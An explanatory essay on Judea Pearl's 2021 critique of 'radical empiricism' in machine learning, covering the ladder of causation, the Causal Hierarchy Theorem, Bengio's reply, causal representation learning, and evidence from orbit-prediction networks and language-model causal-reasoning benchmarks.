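# Judea Pearl's "Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research" (2021)

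## What can data alone not tell a learner?

*Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2021) is a five-page essay in the Journal of Causal Inference by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He argues that machine learning research wrongly assumes that all knowledge comes from observed data, a view he calls radical empiricism. In his terms, the field relies on data fitting, which looks for patterns in data without explicit assumptions about what produced them. He wants researchers to combine data with explicit models of how the data came about. His expediency argument is that evolution took far too long to produce intelligence by trial and error, so researchers should save time by using knowledge that people already have.

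His transparency argument rests on the ladder of causation, a ranking of questions by the kind of information an answer needs. The mathematics is older than the essay. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gave each level its own notation. With X for a treatment and Y for recovery, the levels look like this:

- Association, P(y | x): the probability of y among cases where x happens to hold. How many of the patients who took the drug recovered?
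- Intervention, P(y | do(x)): the probability of y if somebody sets X to x from outside, whatever would otherwise have decided it. How many patients would recover if the hospital gave everyone the drug?
- Counterfactual, P(y_x′ | x, y): the probability that y would have occurred under x′, for a case in which x and y in fact occurred. This patient took the drug and recovered. Would she have recovered without it?

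A structural causal model yields all of these figures. It has a function for each observed variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and unobserved background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. Running the functions unchanged produces the association figures, and replacing the function for X with a constant produces the intervention figures. A counterfactual figure comes from keeping the background factors of the actual case and running the functions again with X changed. All of these computations require the full model, but a learner that only observes has just a sample of its output. Pearl wrote that no such sample yields interventional answers, "regardless of how big the data".

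### From seeing to doing

Take a thousand patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, with these results:

| Group | Patients | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| All treated | 500 | 290 | 58% |
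| All untreated | 500 | 360 | 72% |

The treatment looks harmful by 14 points overall, but helpful by 10 points among severe cases and also among mild cases. Which comparison should a doctor use?

Suppose that severity came first, and that it is the only thing that influenced both the doctors' choice and the recovery. Then the right figure comes from the adjustment formula, in which z runs over the levels of severity:

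P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, derive the adjustment formula in three steps. Probability theory alone allows the split P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)). Giving a drug today cannot change how ill the patient was yesterday, so P(z | do(x)) equals P(z). Since nothing besides severity influences both the choice of treatment and recovery, treated patients at a given severity recover at the same rate as patients of that severity would if somebody imposed the treatment, so P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | x, z). The recovery rate is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 70% with treatment and 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% without, so the treatment helps. The raw 58% for treated patients comes from the same sum with the wrong weights, because four in five of them were severe cases.

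Suppose instead that the ward recorded severity a week after treatment, that the treatment causes severe illness, and that nothing confounds the comparison. The raw figures are now the correct ones to use. With the treatment, 80% of patients become severely ill, compared with 20% without it, and a ten-point benefit at each level of severity does not make up for that. Adjusting for severity would be a mistake, because it would hold constant the harm the treatment does. The same table can therefore support opposite advice, and data from more patients would make the percentages more precise but would not settle which advice is right.

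The data cannot count against either of the two stories. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Pearl notes that the graph of the severity-first story has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it has no testable implications and fits any table. The treatment-first graph is complete in the same way. A timestamp on the severity record is also data, and it would eliminate one story if we assume that causes precede effects. It would not eliminate a third story, in which an unrecorded factor such as income influenced both treatment and recovery. Under that story, the table gives only bounds. Of all patients, 29% took the treatment and recovered, and the untreated half might or might not have recovered if treated, so universal treatment would cure between 29% and 79%. Universal non-treatment would cure between 36% and 86%. These ranges overlap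 so much that the table cannot show whether the treatment helps or harms overall.

The error can also go the other way, making a harmful drug look helpful. In an example constructed by Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not, yet only 25% would survive if everyone were made to take it and 40% if no one could. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly for a symptom that only naturally resistant patients show, so the high survival rate among those who take it is mostly due to their resistance.

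### From doing to imagining

Randomised experiments remove that problem, because a coin toss decides who gets the treatment and nothing about the patient can influence the toss. Another problem remains. Suppose X and U are fair coins, with X observed and U hidden, and there are two possible mechanisms for Y. In the first, Y = U. In the second, Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 when exactly one of the coins is 1. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) builds a family of models from this pair.

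Under both mechanisms, each of the four combinations of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time. If an experimenter sets either variable to 0 or 1, the other is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every possible experiment therefore gives the same result under both mechanisms.

If X = 1 and Y = 1 in a single case, what Y would have been had X been 0 depends on the mechanism. To calculate it, we infer the hidden factor U from what happened, change X, and recompute Y, three steps that Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2023) label abduction, action and prediction in *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality*. If Y = U, then U must have been 1, and Y would still have been 1. If Y = X xor U, then U must have been 0, and Y would have been 0.

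The example has more practical relevance if X is a drug and Y is survival. If Y = U, the drug does nothing for anyone, but if Y = X xor U, it saves half of the patients and kills the other half. A trial of any size would show no average effect in either case, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

These questions matter for judging past decisions. In the drug example above, where universal treatment would lower survival, the full model also shows that only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while about 89% of the untreated survivors would have died with it. So the doctors were choosing well, which neither the raw survival rates nor an experiment on the whole population would have revealed.

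### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Examples prove that data can fall short, but they don't show how often. The general result is the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues circulated in 2020 and published in 2022. For a given true model, a higher level of the ladder collapses into a lower one if every model that agrees with the true one on all the lower-level probabilities also agrees with it on all the higher-level ones. A learner could then answer the higher-level questions using any model that fits its data. The theorem is that the set of true models for which any collapse occurs has measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possibilities has zero probability of being one of them. The proof assumes finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. It assumes nothing about the form of the functions.

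The "almost all" in that statement is needed only for the upper step of the ladder. Between association and intervention, every model has a rival that matches it on all observations but differs on some intervention. If one variable affects another in the original model, a hidden common cause can account for the whole pattern in the rival. If no variable affects another, the rival can include an effect that occurs only in circumstances that never arise without intervention. In one such construction, treatment and recovery are independent in the observed data, yet imposing the treatment would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4, because it works only on a type of patient who never chooses it.

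Experiments can sometimes determine every counterfactual. They do if X is a fair coin and Y copies it, and they do in any fully deterministic model. Such models have measure zero in the mathematical space of models, but a uniform measure over conceivable mechanisms doesn't show how common each one is in reality, and engineers build deterministic machines on purpose. I would put little weight on "measure zero" as a claim about how often experiments fail to determine counterfactuals in practice.

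The hierarchy's failure to collapse means only that at least one higher-level question cannot be answered from lower-level data. Others may be answerable, and many have a partial answer, such as the bounds of 29% and 79% above.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, asked whether anyone could check that they were in one of the exceptional cases. They count a hypothesis as verifiable if some sequence of statistical tests converges on it when it is true, while the rate of false acceptances stays below a fixed bound. Verifiable hypotheses correspond to open sets in a standard topology on probability distributions, so if one holds for a distribution, it also holds for all sufficiently close ones. The cases in which experiments settle every counterfactual form a meager set, which here contains no nonempty open set. Every such case has others arbitrarily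 close to it in which experiments do not settle every counterfactual.

Their proof starts with a population in which half the patients recover whether or not they are treated and half never recover. It then replaces a small fraction of the first half with patients who recover only if treated, and an equal fraction of the second half with patients who recover only if untreated. No experimental result changes, whatever the size of the fraction. So no assumption strong enough to justify every counterfactual inference can be verified, even by a learner that sees a sample from every conceivable experiment and knows the temporal order of the variables.

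This result is awkward for both sides of Pearl's dispute, because data can neither supply the assumptions nor confirm an expert's model if that model is detailed enough to answer every counterfactual.

### Larger networks and more observations

Neural networks can approximate practically any function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examines whether this lets a big enough network learn causal structure from data. It defines neural causal models, which are structural causal models whose functions are neural networks, and proves that for every structural causal model some neural one matches it at all three levels. Neural networks therefore have the capacity to represent causal structure. But the paper also proves that the hierarchy theorem holds for neural models, so this capacity doesn't remove the limits on what they can learn from data alone.

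The two results are compatible because what a network can represent is different from what training can find. The networks that fit the observations include the correct model, but also others that give different answers about interventions. Using a larger network adds to that set. The architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser together determine which one training returns. They act as an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some explanations of the data over others. This bias may be a good one, but it doesn't come from the observations.

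More observations reduce sampling error, but they don't necessarily reduce the disagreement among models that fit the data perfectly. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) show that, in the worst case, any learner's expected error about interventions is at least half the largest disagreement between two such models. This lower bound depends on which configurations have appeared in the data, not on how many times. If some configurations never appear, the bound stays above zero whenever an allowed intervention would expose the difference between the models.

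They also show the effect in image classifiers. They coloured handwritten digits so that the hue of the ink tracked the digit's value, and trained convolutional networks on 60,000 examples. The networks made no errors on held-out images of the same sort, but that accuracy did not reveal how they would classify individual digits edited so that hue no longer tracked shape. On those edits, their predictions differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time, as often as hue-based labels do.

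Emadi measures the information missing from observational data as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that would output the interventional answers for a learner that already has the exact observational ones. His main construction has one root variable, which is a fair coin, a layer of m variables that copy it, and a second layer of m variables. Each second-layer variable is 1 only if the root and a hidden subset of the first layer are all 1. Without intervention, all the variables are always equal, so a line of code can describe the whole distribution. Forcing one first-layer variable to 0 makes exactly those second-layer variables that depend on it drop to 0, while the rest remain fair coins. Each of the m² possible links between the layers may be present or absent, so the interventional answers can take m² further bits to describe.

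For 101 variables, that makes 2,500 bits in addition to the observational data, which amount to one coin toss copied 101 times. No amount of observation reduces this number, and tolerating moderate errors in the answers does not reduce it much.

This worst case is artificial, since only two of the system's possible states ever occur. Emadi also considers milder conditions, in which every state has some chance of occurring, no hidden factor affects two variables, and every statistical independence in the data reflects the causal graph (an assumption called faithfulness). The worst case for 101 variables then falls to about 530 bits. If the learner also knows the graph, the gap shrinks to a constant. Hidden common causes widen the gap again, even when the learner knows the graph.

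### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits only learners that have nothing but lower-level data. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, and much of their chapter is about ways around it.

Experiments are the most obvious source of information that passive data lacks. In the 101-variable system, 50 well-chosen interventions are enough to recover every link if the exact distribution resulting from each is known. Khanzadeh and colleagues needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what their image classifiers responded to, assuming the true explanation was among the candidates. Some certificates were invalid when a network bypassed a component that every candidate relied on, and twenty random checks exposed 69% of these invalid certificates. Reinforcement learning routinely gathers interventional data, since the system acts and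 observes the consequences. Passive records can still add information. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes environments that respond identically to interventions but produce different observational records.

If a learner also knows the causal graph and there are no hidden common causes, observations determine the effect of every intervention. Some effects can be determined even when there is a hidden common cause. For example, if X influences Y only through a measured intermediate Z, and the hidden cause does not directly affect Z, a formula recovers the effect of X on Y from observational data. Xia and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure for neural networks. They build the graph into the architecture and train two networks to fit the same observations, one while minimizing the effect in question and the other while maximizing it. If both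 networks give the same effect, the data and the graph determine it. Otherwise, the procedure reports failure.

None of this requires a person to draw the graph. Algorithms can find parts of it in observational data, given faithfulness or a similar assumption, and more of it in experimental data. Ibeling and Icard note that passive observation is enough to learn any linear model with independent, non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes. Somebody still has to assume linearity or faithfulness, and those assumptions do not come from the data. But a general assumption about mechanisms is a far smaller contribution than a causal model of the problem at hand, and a designer could build it into a learner once.

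The theorem also does not apply to learners whose data already contain causal statements. Emadi makes this point about tests that give a language model a causal graph or story, and text written by people who know what causes what is a similar case. The theorem shows that a learner restricted to observations needs something more, but it does not require that addition to be explicit. An inductive bias implicit in a network's architecture would satisfy the mathematics as well as a diagram would, though nobody could inspect it in the same way.

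## How have machine learning researchers and philosophers replied?

The only direct reply on record came from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. Pearl posted a first version of the essay on his blog in July 2020, then added the emails he and Bengio exchanged about it on 3 and 4 August (Pearl, 2020).

Bengio responded to a sentence in which Pearl names two sources of information for learning, data and "man-made models of how data are generated". He thought this made sense for a scientist who already knows a good deal about the structure of a problem, but he listed four learners it does not fit: a child under about three, who has little formal knowledge; a chimpanzee, which comes to understand cause and effect in its surroundings; a robot meant to learn about the world without human theories; and an AI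 meant to find theories well beyond those humans have. All four must discover causal as well as statistical knowledge, presumably from observations that include the effects of their own or other agents' interventions. Bengio wrote that such observations are "still data, just of a richer kind".

He admitted that ignoring knowledge we have may seem silly, but he gave three reasons for studying learners that lack it. What we think we know is sometimes wrong or incomplete. Researchers also want to explain how a mind without language makes sense of the world. And working in this harder setting might speed up the discovery of the learning principles that both tasks require.

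Bengio is right that experiments produce data, but the Causal Hierarchy Theorem applies to experimental data too. This richer data reduces the need for assumptions but does not remove it.

Pearl did not dispute the point about interventions, and said that he counted a child's "playful manipulations" among the stimuli it learns from. He replied that Bengio's well-informed scientist matters only to the expediency argument, and that causal modelling also offers a domain-independent "template" with blanks that experience fills. He argued that a baby and a chimpanzee exposed to the same stimuli will come to understand the world differently because the baby starts with the richer template. He concluded that every machine learning researcher should study the template's mathematics, whether she gets her causal model from an expert or discovers it in data. He compared discovering a model without this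 knowledge to looking for a needle in a haystack without ever having seen a needle, which is close to impossible, and he thought most machine learning researchers were in that position.

Bengio's last email begins "Agreed." He added that he would class what Pearl calls a template as an inductive bias, and that inductive biases can be fairly general.

### What is left to disagree about

In an addendum to the published essay, Pearl presents the remaining dispute as whether causal reasoning is a variant of machine learning, perhaps a special inductive bias, or machine learning is a supplement to causal inference. He takes the second view. Even for discovering causal structure, he wants existing causal theory to guide the search, because it already specifies which features of the world make a given structure discoverable.

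Some of this dispute is about labels, which don't affect how to build a learner. A structural causal model with unspecified functions is an inductive bias in Bengio's sense, and a learner that learns those functions is doing causal inference in Pearl's sense.

Where the structure comes from matters more. In the essay, Pearl asks for models made by people, whereas the baby's template is inborn and the same for every domain. This is a large concession to Bengio. But although a learner can use a universal template to represent both stories about the hospital table in the previous section, it can't work out from the template whether severity came before treatment. It needs to get that from a person or from the right kind of data. Pearl argues on grounds of expediency for asking an expert when there is one, while Bengio wants to know how far a learner can get without asking.

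They also seem to differ on whether anyone has to understand the template before a machine can have it. The needle comparison conflates two searchers. The baby has a template but has never studied one, while the researchers lack the theory. Evolution produced the baby's template without a causal theory, so blind search can evidently succeed. Pearl could reply, as in his expediency argument, that evolution took far too long. But then the needle comparison is about saving time, and the addendum's "probably impossible" is too strong.

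### Discovering the variables

Bengio's side already had a programme for his four learners, which Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) set out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* six months after the emails, with Bengio as one of seven authors. They accept much of Pearl's diagnosis, agreeing that statistical learning gives a superficial description that holds only while conditions stay fixed. They propose replacing expert knowledge with "weak and generic assumptions" wherever possible.

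Schölkopf and colleagues also start one step earlier than Pearl usually does, with the choice of variables for the causal graph. In most causal research a person has already chosen them, but a camera provides only pixels. The researchers therefore suppose that a structural causal model links hidden variables S₁, …, Sₙ, and that the learner receives only X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where G is an unknown function that turns the state of the world into an image. The learner has to recover both the variables and the arrows between them.

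Their main assumption is the principle of independent causal mechanisms: the process that sets each variable, given its causes, neither influences the other processes nor carries information about them. Take the altitude A and the average temperature T of weather stations. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting up their joint distribution:

P(A, T) = P(A) P(T | A) = P(T) P(A | T)

The first split follows the causal direction because altitude affects temperature. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of high and low stations, so P(A) differs between them, but P(T | A) hardly changes because the same physics makes high places cold in both countries. In the second split, both factors generally change. A learning algorithm with data from both countries could therefore select the direction in which fewer factors change.

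Schölkopf and colleagues generalise this into the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. If a finger moves and a cube falls, many pixels change, but only a couple of variables change in a description in terms of fingers and cubes. Sparse change can therefore serve as a training signal for finding the right variables. Bengio and others had earlier suggested another signal, speed of adaptation, because a model whose causal arrows point the right way has less to relearn after an intervention.

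All of this requires data from more than one environment, or set of conditions. With data from a single fixed distribution, the authors write, the problem is ill-defined, because infinitely many solutions fit equally well. In the linear case, for example, suppose X = BZ, where Z is the list of hidden variables and B is a matrix that mixes them into the observations X. For any invertible matrix M, the variables MZ and the mixing matrix BM⁻¹ produce the same X, so no amount of data from that distribution can show whether the real hidden variables are Z or the blends in MZ.

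Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, show how much extra information is enough to recover hidden variables in linear models without causal loops. They assume a baseline environment with no intervention, and a set of interventions such that, for any two hidden variables, one intervention affects the first but not the second and another does the reverse. They also assume that the background noise varies between two settings, by a different factor for each variable. The learner can then recover the variables (up to their order and scale), the causal graph, the mixing matrix and which variables each intervention affected. The number of interventions need only grow with the logarithm of the number of variables, so 13 interventions can satisfy the condition on pairs for 1,000 hidden variables. If each intervention affected only one variable, the number of interventions would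 have to grow in proportion to the number of variables.

This is close to what Bengio asked for, since no expert draws a graph or names a variable. But the theorem assumes linearity, and its condition on pairs implies that every hidden variable is reached by at least one intervention. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) notes that most results of this kind require interventions on all the hidden variables, and that experiments on cells rarely provide these.

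Tests of causal representation learning on physical equipment have gone badly. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and some light sensors. The experimenters set the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters, so they knew the correct values of all five settings. A simple network trained with the correct labels could recover all five from the images, which shows that the images contain the necessary information.

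They tried one method from each of three families, and none recovered the settings consistently. They gave one method, designed for data from interventions, 60,000 images taken at a baseline and under interventions on each of the five settings. It scored 0.29, where 1 means perfect recovery. It scored 0.89 on images from a noise-free simulator of the same tunnel, so ordinary camera and sensor noise is the most likely cause of the lower score. Another method could not separate the two filter angles, even though it had a sensor reading that tracked one of them almost perfectly. Most of the methods also failed on the simulated data.

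The tunnel tests only how well methods handle a real process that turns causes into images, since the experimenters generated the causal relations among the settings artificially. Still, it is a much simpler system than a kitchen or a cell. Successes elsewhere also need careful reading, because *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that the standard scores for recovery, including the one above, depend on assumptions about the true factors and the sample size that papers usually leave unstated. The programme has theorems that establish when a learner can find causal variables by itself, but in 2025 its representative methods could not reliably find five such variables in the tunnel.

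### Who is a radical empiricist?

Pearl writes that others have seen modern neural networks as a triumph of "Radical Empiricism" over its rationalist rivals, and he cites two authors for this. One is Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in machine learning, whose article *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* appeared on the website KDnuggets in 2015. Lipton asks why deep learning works so well with almost no mathematical guarantees, and he credits large labelled datasets, testing on held-out data and faster computers. By "empiricism" he means trusting experiments over proofs. He is not writing about where knowledge originally comes from, as Pearl is, and he does not use the word "radical". A learner that used a hand-drawn causal graph and had no theorems behind it could be empiricist in his sense.

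One of Lipton's points does bear on Pearl's proposal. He observes that many guarantees depend on plainly false assumptions about how the data arose. His example is a model that treats a document as a series of independent draws of topics and words. The model is a man-made account of how data come about, and Lipton calls it remarkably useful even though nobody writes that way.

William James, whom Pearl lists among the forebears of the view he criticises, meant something different by "radical empiricism." In the preface to *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), he described it as a postulate, a statement of fact and a conclusion. The postulate is that philosophers should debate only things they can define in terms drawn from experience. The statement of fact is that people experience the relations between things as directly as the things themselves. The conclusion is that experience holds together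 without an outside principle to connect its parts. This doctrine concerns what experience contains and does not require a mind that starts out empty. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James had argued that a good part of the mind's structure did not come from experience. His position that people can directly experience connections is a poor match for one on which they find only conditional probabilities.

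Pearl's other citation is to the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who has since rejected the radical label for deep learning. In *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, the opening chapter of a book, Buckner (2023) argues that radical empiricism and radical nativism are both false, since nearly all knowledge has both innate and experiential sources. He argues that no influential empiricist believed in a completely unstructured mind. Locke and Hume denied that we are born with ideas, but they relied on inborn faculties such as memory, imagination and reflection. For Buckner, the open question is how many innate concepts and special-purpose learning systems a mind needs. Nativists propose many, some specific to subjects such as disease or kinship, while empiricists want a few general faculties that work on any subject.

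Buckner thinks deep learning supports the empiricists on this version of the question. A convolutional network has a built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a nativist critic of deep learning, regards this as innate knowledge that should embarrass the network's users. Buckner replies that the assumption contains no facts about any subject and also helps with non-spatial data. He recommends building AI from several such general modules, each acting as a faculty, and calls this approach the "new empiricist DoGMA", for domain-general modular architecture. He says real radical empiricists appear mostly in social media posts. He also connects the radical view with what he considers a popular misreading of "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 post in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that general methods using more computation beat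 hand-coded knowledge.

Buckner quotes Pearl's 2021 essay as an example of worry about radical empiricism. He remarks in a note that Pearl cares less about what is innate in humans than about whether causation is real or, as Hume's sceptical followers hold, merely a pattern of regularities. In another note he calls Pearl's demand perhaps the most modest in the rationalist camp, because Pearl asks only for machinery to represent and reason about causes, and a general faculty of imagination might provide some of it.

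Buckner has the stronger case on the history, and few deep learning researchers hold the view that Pearl attributes to the field. But this only slightly weakens the transparency argument. Buckner lists general biases that Bengio and a colleague have recommended, including convolution, depth, recurrence and attention. None of these by itself distinguishes seeing from doing. If Buckner's imagination module is to simulate actions correctly, its designers must either build in that distinction or explain how the module learns it.

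### Useful models and learned worlds

The statistician Joshua Loftus addresses the same argument, though not in reply to Pearl's essay. In *Position: The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* (2024), he says that two attitudes limit the use of causal methods. Like Pearl, he criticizes computer scientists for preferring algorithms with few or no assumptions, which he says are easier to automate and sell. But he also blames the many scientists who insist on using only "correct" causal models and so often use none.

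Loftus says that people therefore draw causal conclusions without taking responsibility for them. He cites a survey of observational studies published in four leading medical journals in 2010. In 56% of them the authors recommended a medical practice, and only 14% of those called for a randomised trial to confirm the finding. An explicit causal model would expose such reasoning to criticism, because a causal model can fail in more ways than a predictive one. If an experimenter changes X and Y stays the same, that is evidence against the claim that X causes Y, but not against a formula that predicts Y from X.

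Loftus would judge a causal model by whether it is useful for a given purpose, as engineers judge classical mechanics when they design a car. This is a reasonable response to the result that data cannot confirm all the assumptions behind counterfactual reasoning, because it doesn't require that confirmation. It works less well when rival models lead to opposite decisions. A doctor using the hospital table can find out which graph is more useful only by learning something about which one is true, and Loftus himself warns that choosing the wrong one can harm people.

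Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, is more confident about learning from observation. In a conversation published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), he says he thinks an intelligent machine needs a "world model" that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action the machine might take. LeCun calls this a causal model. His architecture for learning one, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), compresses its input into an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable detail, and predicts within that representation instead of pixel by pixel. He expects machines to learn from data what scientists now have to put into equations by hand. His example of learning by experiment is infants, who at around eight months repeatedly drop toys from a high chair and watch them fall.

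The infant's experiments do yield causal knowledge, because no hidden factor is likely to determine both which toy she drops and whether it falls. A machine that chooses its own actions can also rule out such factors, but one that learns from recordings of other people's actions cannot. Its predictions may therefore mislead in the same way as the hospital's raw recovery rates.

LeCun also points to astronomy, where people who could not move a planet still arrived at models that are "kind of causal". Yet he notes that astronomers predicted the planets' paths quite well for centuries before they put the Sun at the centre, so predicting well did not lead them to the right structure. In his account, the advantage of the Sun-centred model was that it made the predictions far simpler, and a preference for simpler representations is one more inductive bias.

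## What have AI systems since 2021 shown about its claims?

Two groups of researchers have run experiments similar to LeCun's astronomical example. They trained neural networks on the paths of planets to find out whether a network that predicts orbits well also learns Newton's law of gravity.

### Orbits and gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems and wrote out each one as a sequence of positions. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of the variation that predictions account for) above 0.9999.

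Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To see whether the network had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it a little further on examples of the true force and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor even for our own solar system. When they fitted formulas to its predictions for five samples of simulated systems, they got five different laws, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Fitting formulas to the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbour method, which was given the true masses, positions and velocities, produced Newton's law for all five samples.

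A light planet's mass, m₂, hardly affects its orbit, so it may seem unfair to expect a network that sees only orbits to recover it. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two true forces from every test system in the extra training. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the network's inductive bias. The original design divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and initially treated neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols. Even after training, the network had only a rough map of the bins' positions, and without accurate distances it could not compute a force. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors. This version predicted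 well, and its internal activity encoded the dimensions of each orbit's ellipse almost perfectly. This matched Kepler's description of the planets, which preceded Newton's. The network encoded the gravitational force precisely, with an R² of 0.999, only when the researchers restricted it to the last two positions. The R² was about 0.9 for a network that could use a hundred positions.

The Keplerian network also made more accurate forecasts than the Newtonian one, because fitting a curve to a hundred points is less sensitive to noise than calculating from two. A developer who selected for accuracy alone would have chosen the Keplerian network.

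The restriction to two positions is the kind of general assumption Bengio had in mind. It assumes only that the near future depends on the immediate past, and nothing about gravity. But Liu and colleagues chose it because they knew that Newton's equation has this form, and they knew which quantities to look for inside the network. Someone who did not already know the answer would have had less reason to limit the network this way, especially since this made its predictions worse. Their test was also easier than the original, with a single planet and a star of fixed mass, so the network could at most learn how force varies with distance.

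### Learning from text

Language models do much better on causal questions than the orbit network did on gravity, and Pearl's explanation is that they don't learn from raw data. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), Mackenzie, a mathematician and journalist who wrote *The Book of Why* with Pearl, asked him about ChatGPT. Pearl said he had to reconsider his proof that observational studies cannot answer causal questions, because he had overlooked the possibility that training text would contain causal information.

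Pearl tried ChatGPT on an example from a book he co-wrote. A captain signals to two riflemen, both shoot, and the prisoner dies. Pearl asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. ChatGPT began by remarking on the danger of shooting people. After more prompting, it answered that the prisoner would still be dead because the second rifleman would have fired, and Pearl gave this answer an A+. He still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model, and expected that a problem with the same structure, but about inoculations, would need the same prompting again.

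In the same interview, Pearl said that the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore", which was an overstatement. His later wording is better. In Making Sense's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (January 2026), a podcast conversation with Sam Harris, he said that language models summarise world models that people have written and put on the web. In a later podcast, The Peterman Pod's *Turing Award Winner*, he said that they "do not violate the restriction of the ladder" because their input already includes information from the ladder's higher levels. They read what doctors concluded from patient data, along with the doctors' biases. The mathematics of the ladder is unchanged, but Pearl no longer assumes that machine learning systems in general have only lower-level data.

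His explanation also limits what language models can show about the expediency argument. They did not have to repeat evolution's path from amoeba to Einstein, because their training data already included the papers of Einstein and other scientists. Their success is therefore poor evidence that raw data would have been enough, but better evidence that a formal model is unnecessary. ChatGPT eventually gave the right answer about the firing squad when prompted in ordinary prose, without a causal graph.

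It is harder to tell how well language models reason about causes than their scores suggest. The best-known test, CLadder (2023), is a program that picks a causal graph and some probabilities, turns them into a story with a yes-or-no question, and computes the answer with Pearl's theory. The questions cover all three levels of Pearl's ladder of causation. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated nearly 9,900 new questions. GPT-3.5 answered 55.5% correctly, GPT-4 71.0%, and GPT-5.5 94.7% when it could reason before answering.

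They then trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of decision trees, on superficial features such as question length and whether the first probability in the question was larger than the second. It scored 86.8%. Deleting the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 points. When probabilities required for the calculation were deleted, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" made GPT-5.2 go from always right to almost always wrong. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned patterns in the generator's output from its many public copies.

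Pearl has argued that a machine that can fake causal understanding has it, because there are far too many possible questions for the machine to store the answers. The random forest shows that this argument fails when the test is predictable.

The evidence casts more doubt on CLadder than on the models. On counterfactual questions about deterministic systems, the type closest to the firing squad example, the random forest scored 48.6%, no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 scored 94.0% with reasoning and 70.1% without. The superficial features that Clarke and colleagues identified cannot explain GPT-5.5's results, and it isn't obvious why extra reasoning would be needed to apply a memorised pattern.

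They also report that the models fail on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions. All nine results for commercial models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, fell between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest reached 79.1%. It would be strange for several generations of progress to make no difference, so requiring a one-word answer or a fault in the questions might be partly responsible. Still, anyone who cites a high CLadder score as proof of causal reasoning now has to explain the random forest's results.

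### Learning by acting

Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning had reached "level one and three-fourths". A chess program that has played many games can learn which of two moves more often leads to checkmate. He said that without a causal model, it can't infer anything about a third move it has never tried, or work out the combined effect of two interventions from their separate effects.

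In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that adapts well enough must have learned a causal model. The agent makes a decision whose reward depends on the state of its environment. The researchers change the environment by intervening on its variables, or by choosing at random among several interventions. They tell the agent what they have changed, but it cannot practise under the new conditions. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected reward and the highest possible expected reward.

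The proof works by reading the causal model off the agent's choices. Suppose, as a simple case, that the agent wins a dollar for guessing whether Y will be 0 or 1, and that we want to find p, the probability that Y = 1 if somebody sets X to 1. We tell the agent that with probability q somebody will set X to 1, and that otherwise somebody will set Y to 0. Y will then be 1 with probability qp, so a perfect agent guesses 1 only when qp is more than one half. If we raise q gradually and the agent switches its guess at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. (If p is below one half, the same method works with Y set to 1 instead.)

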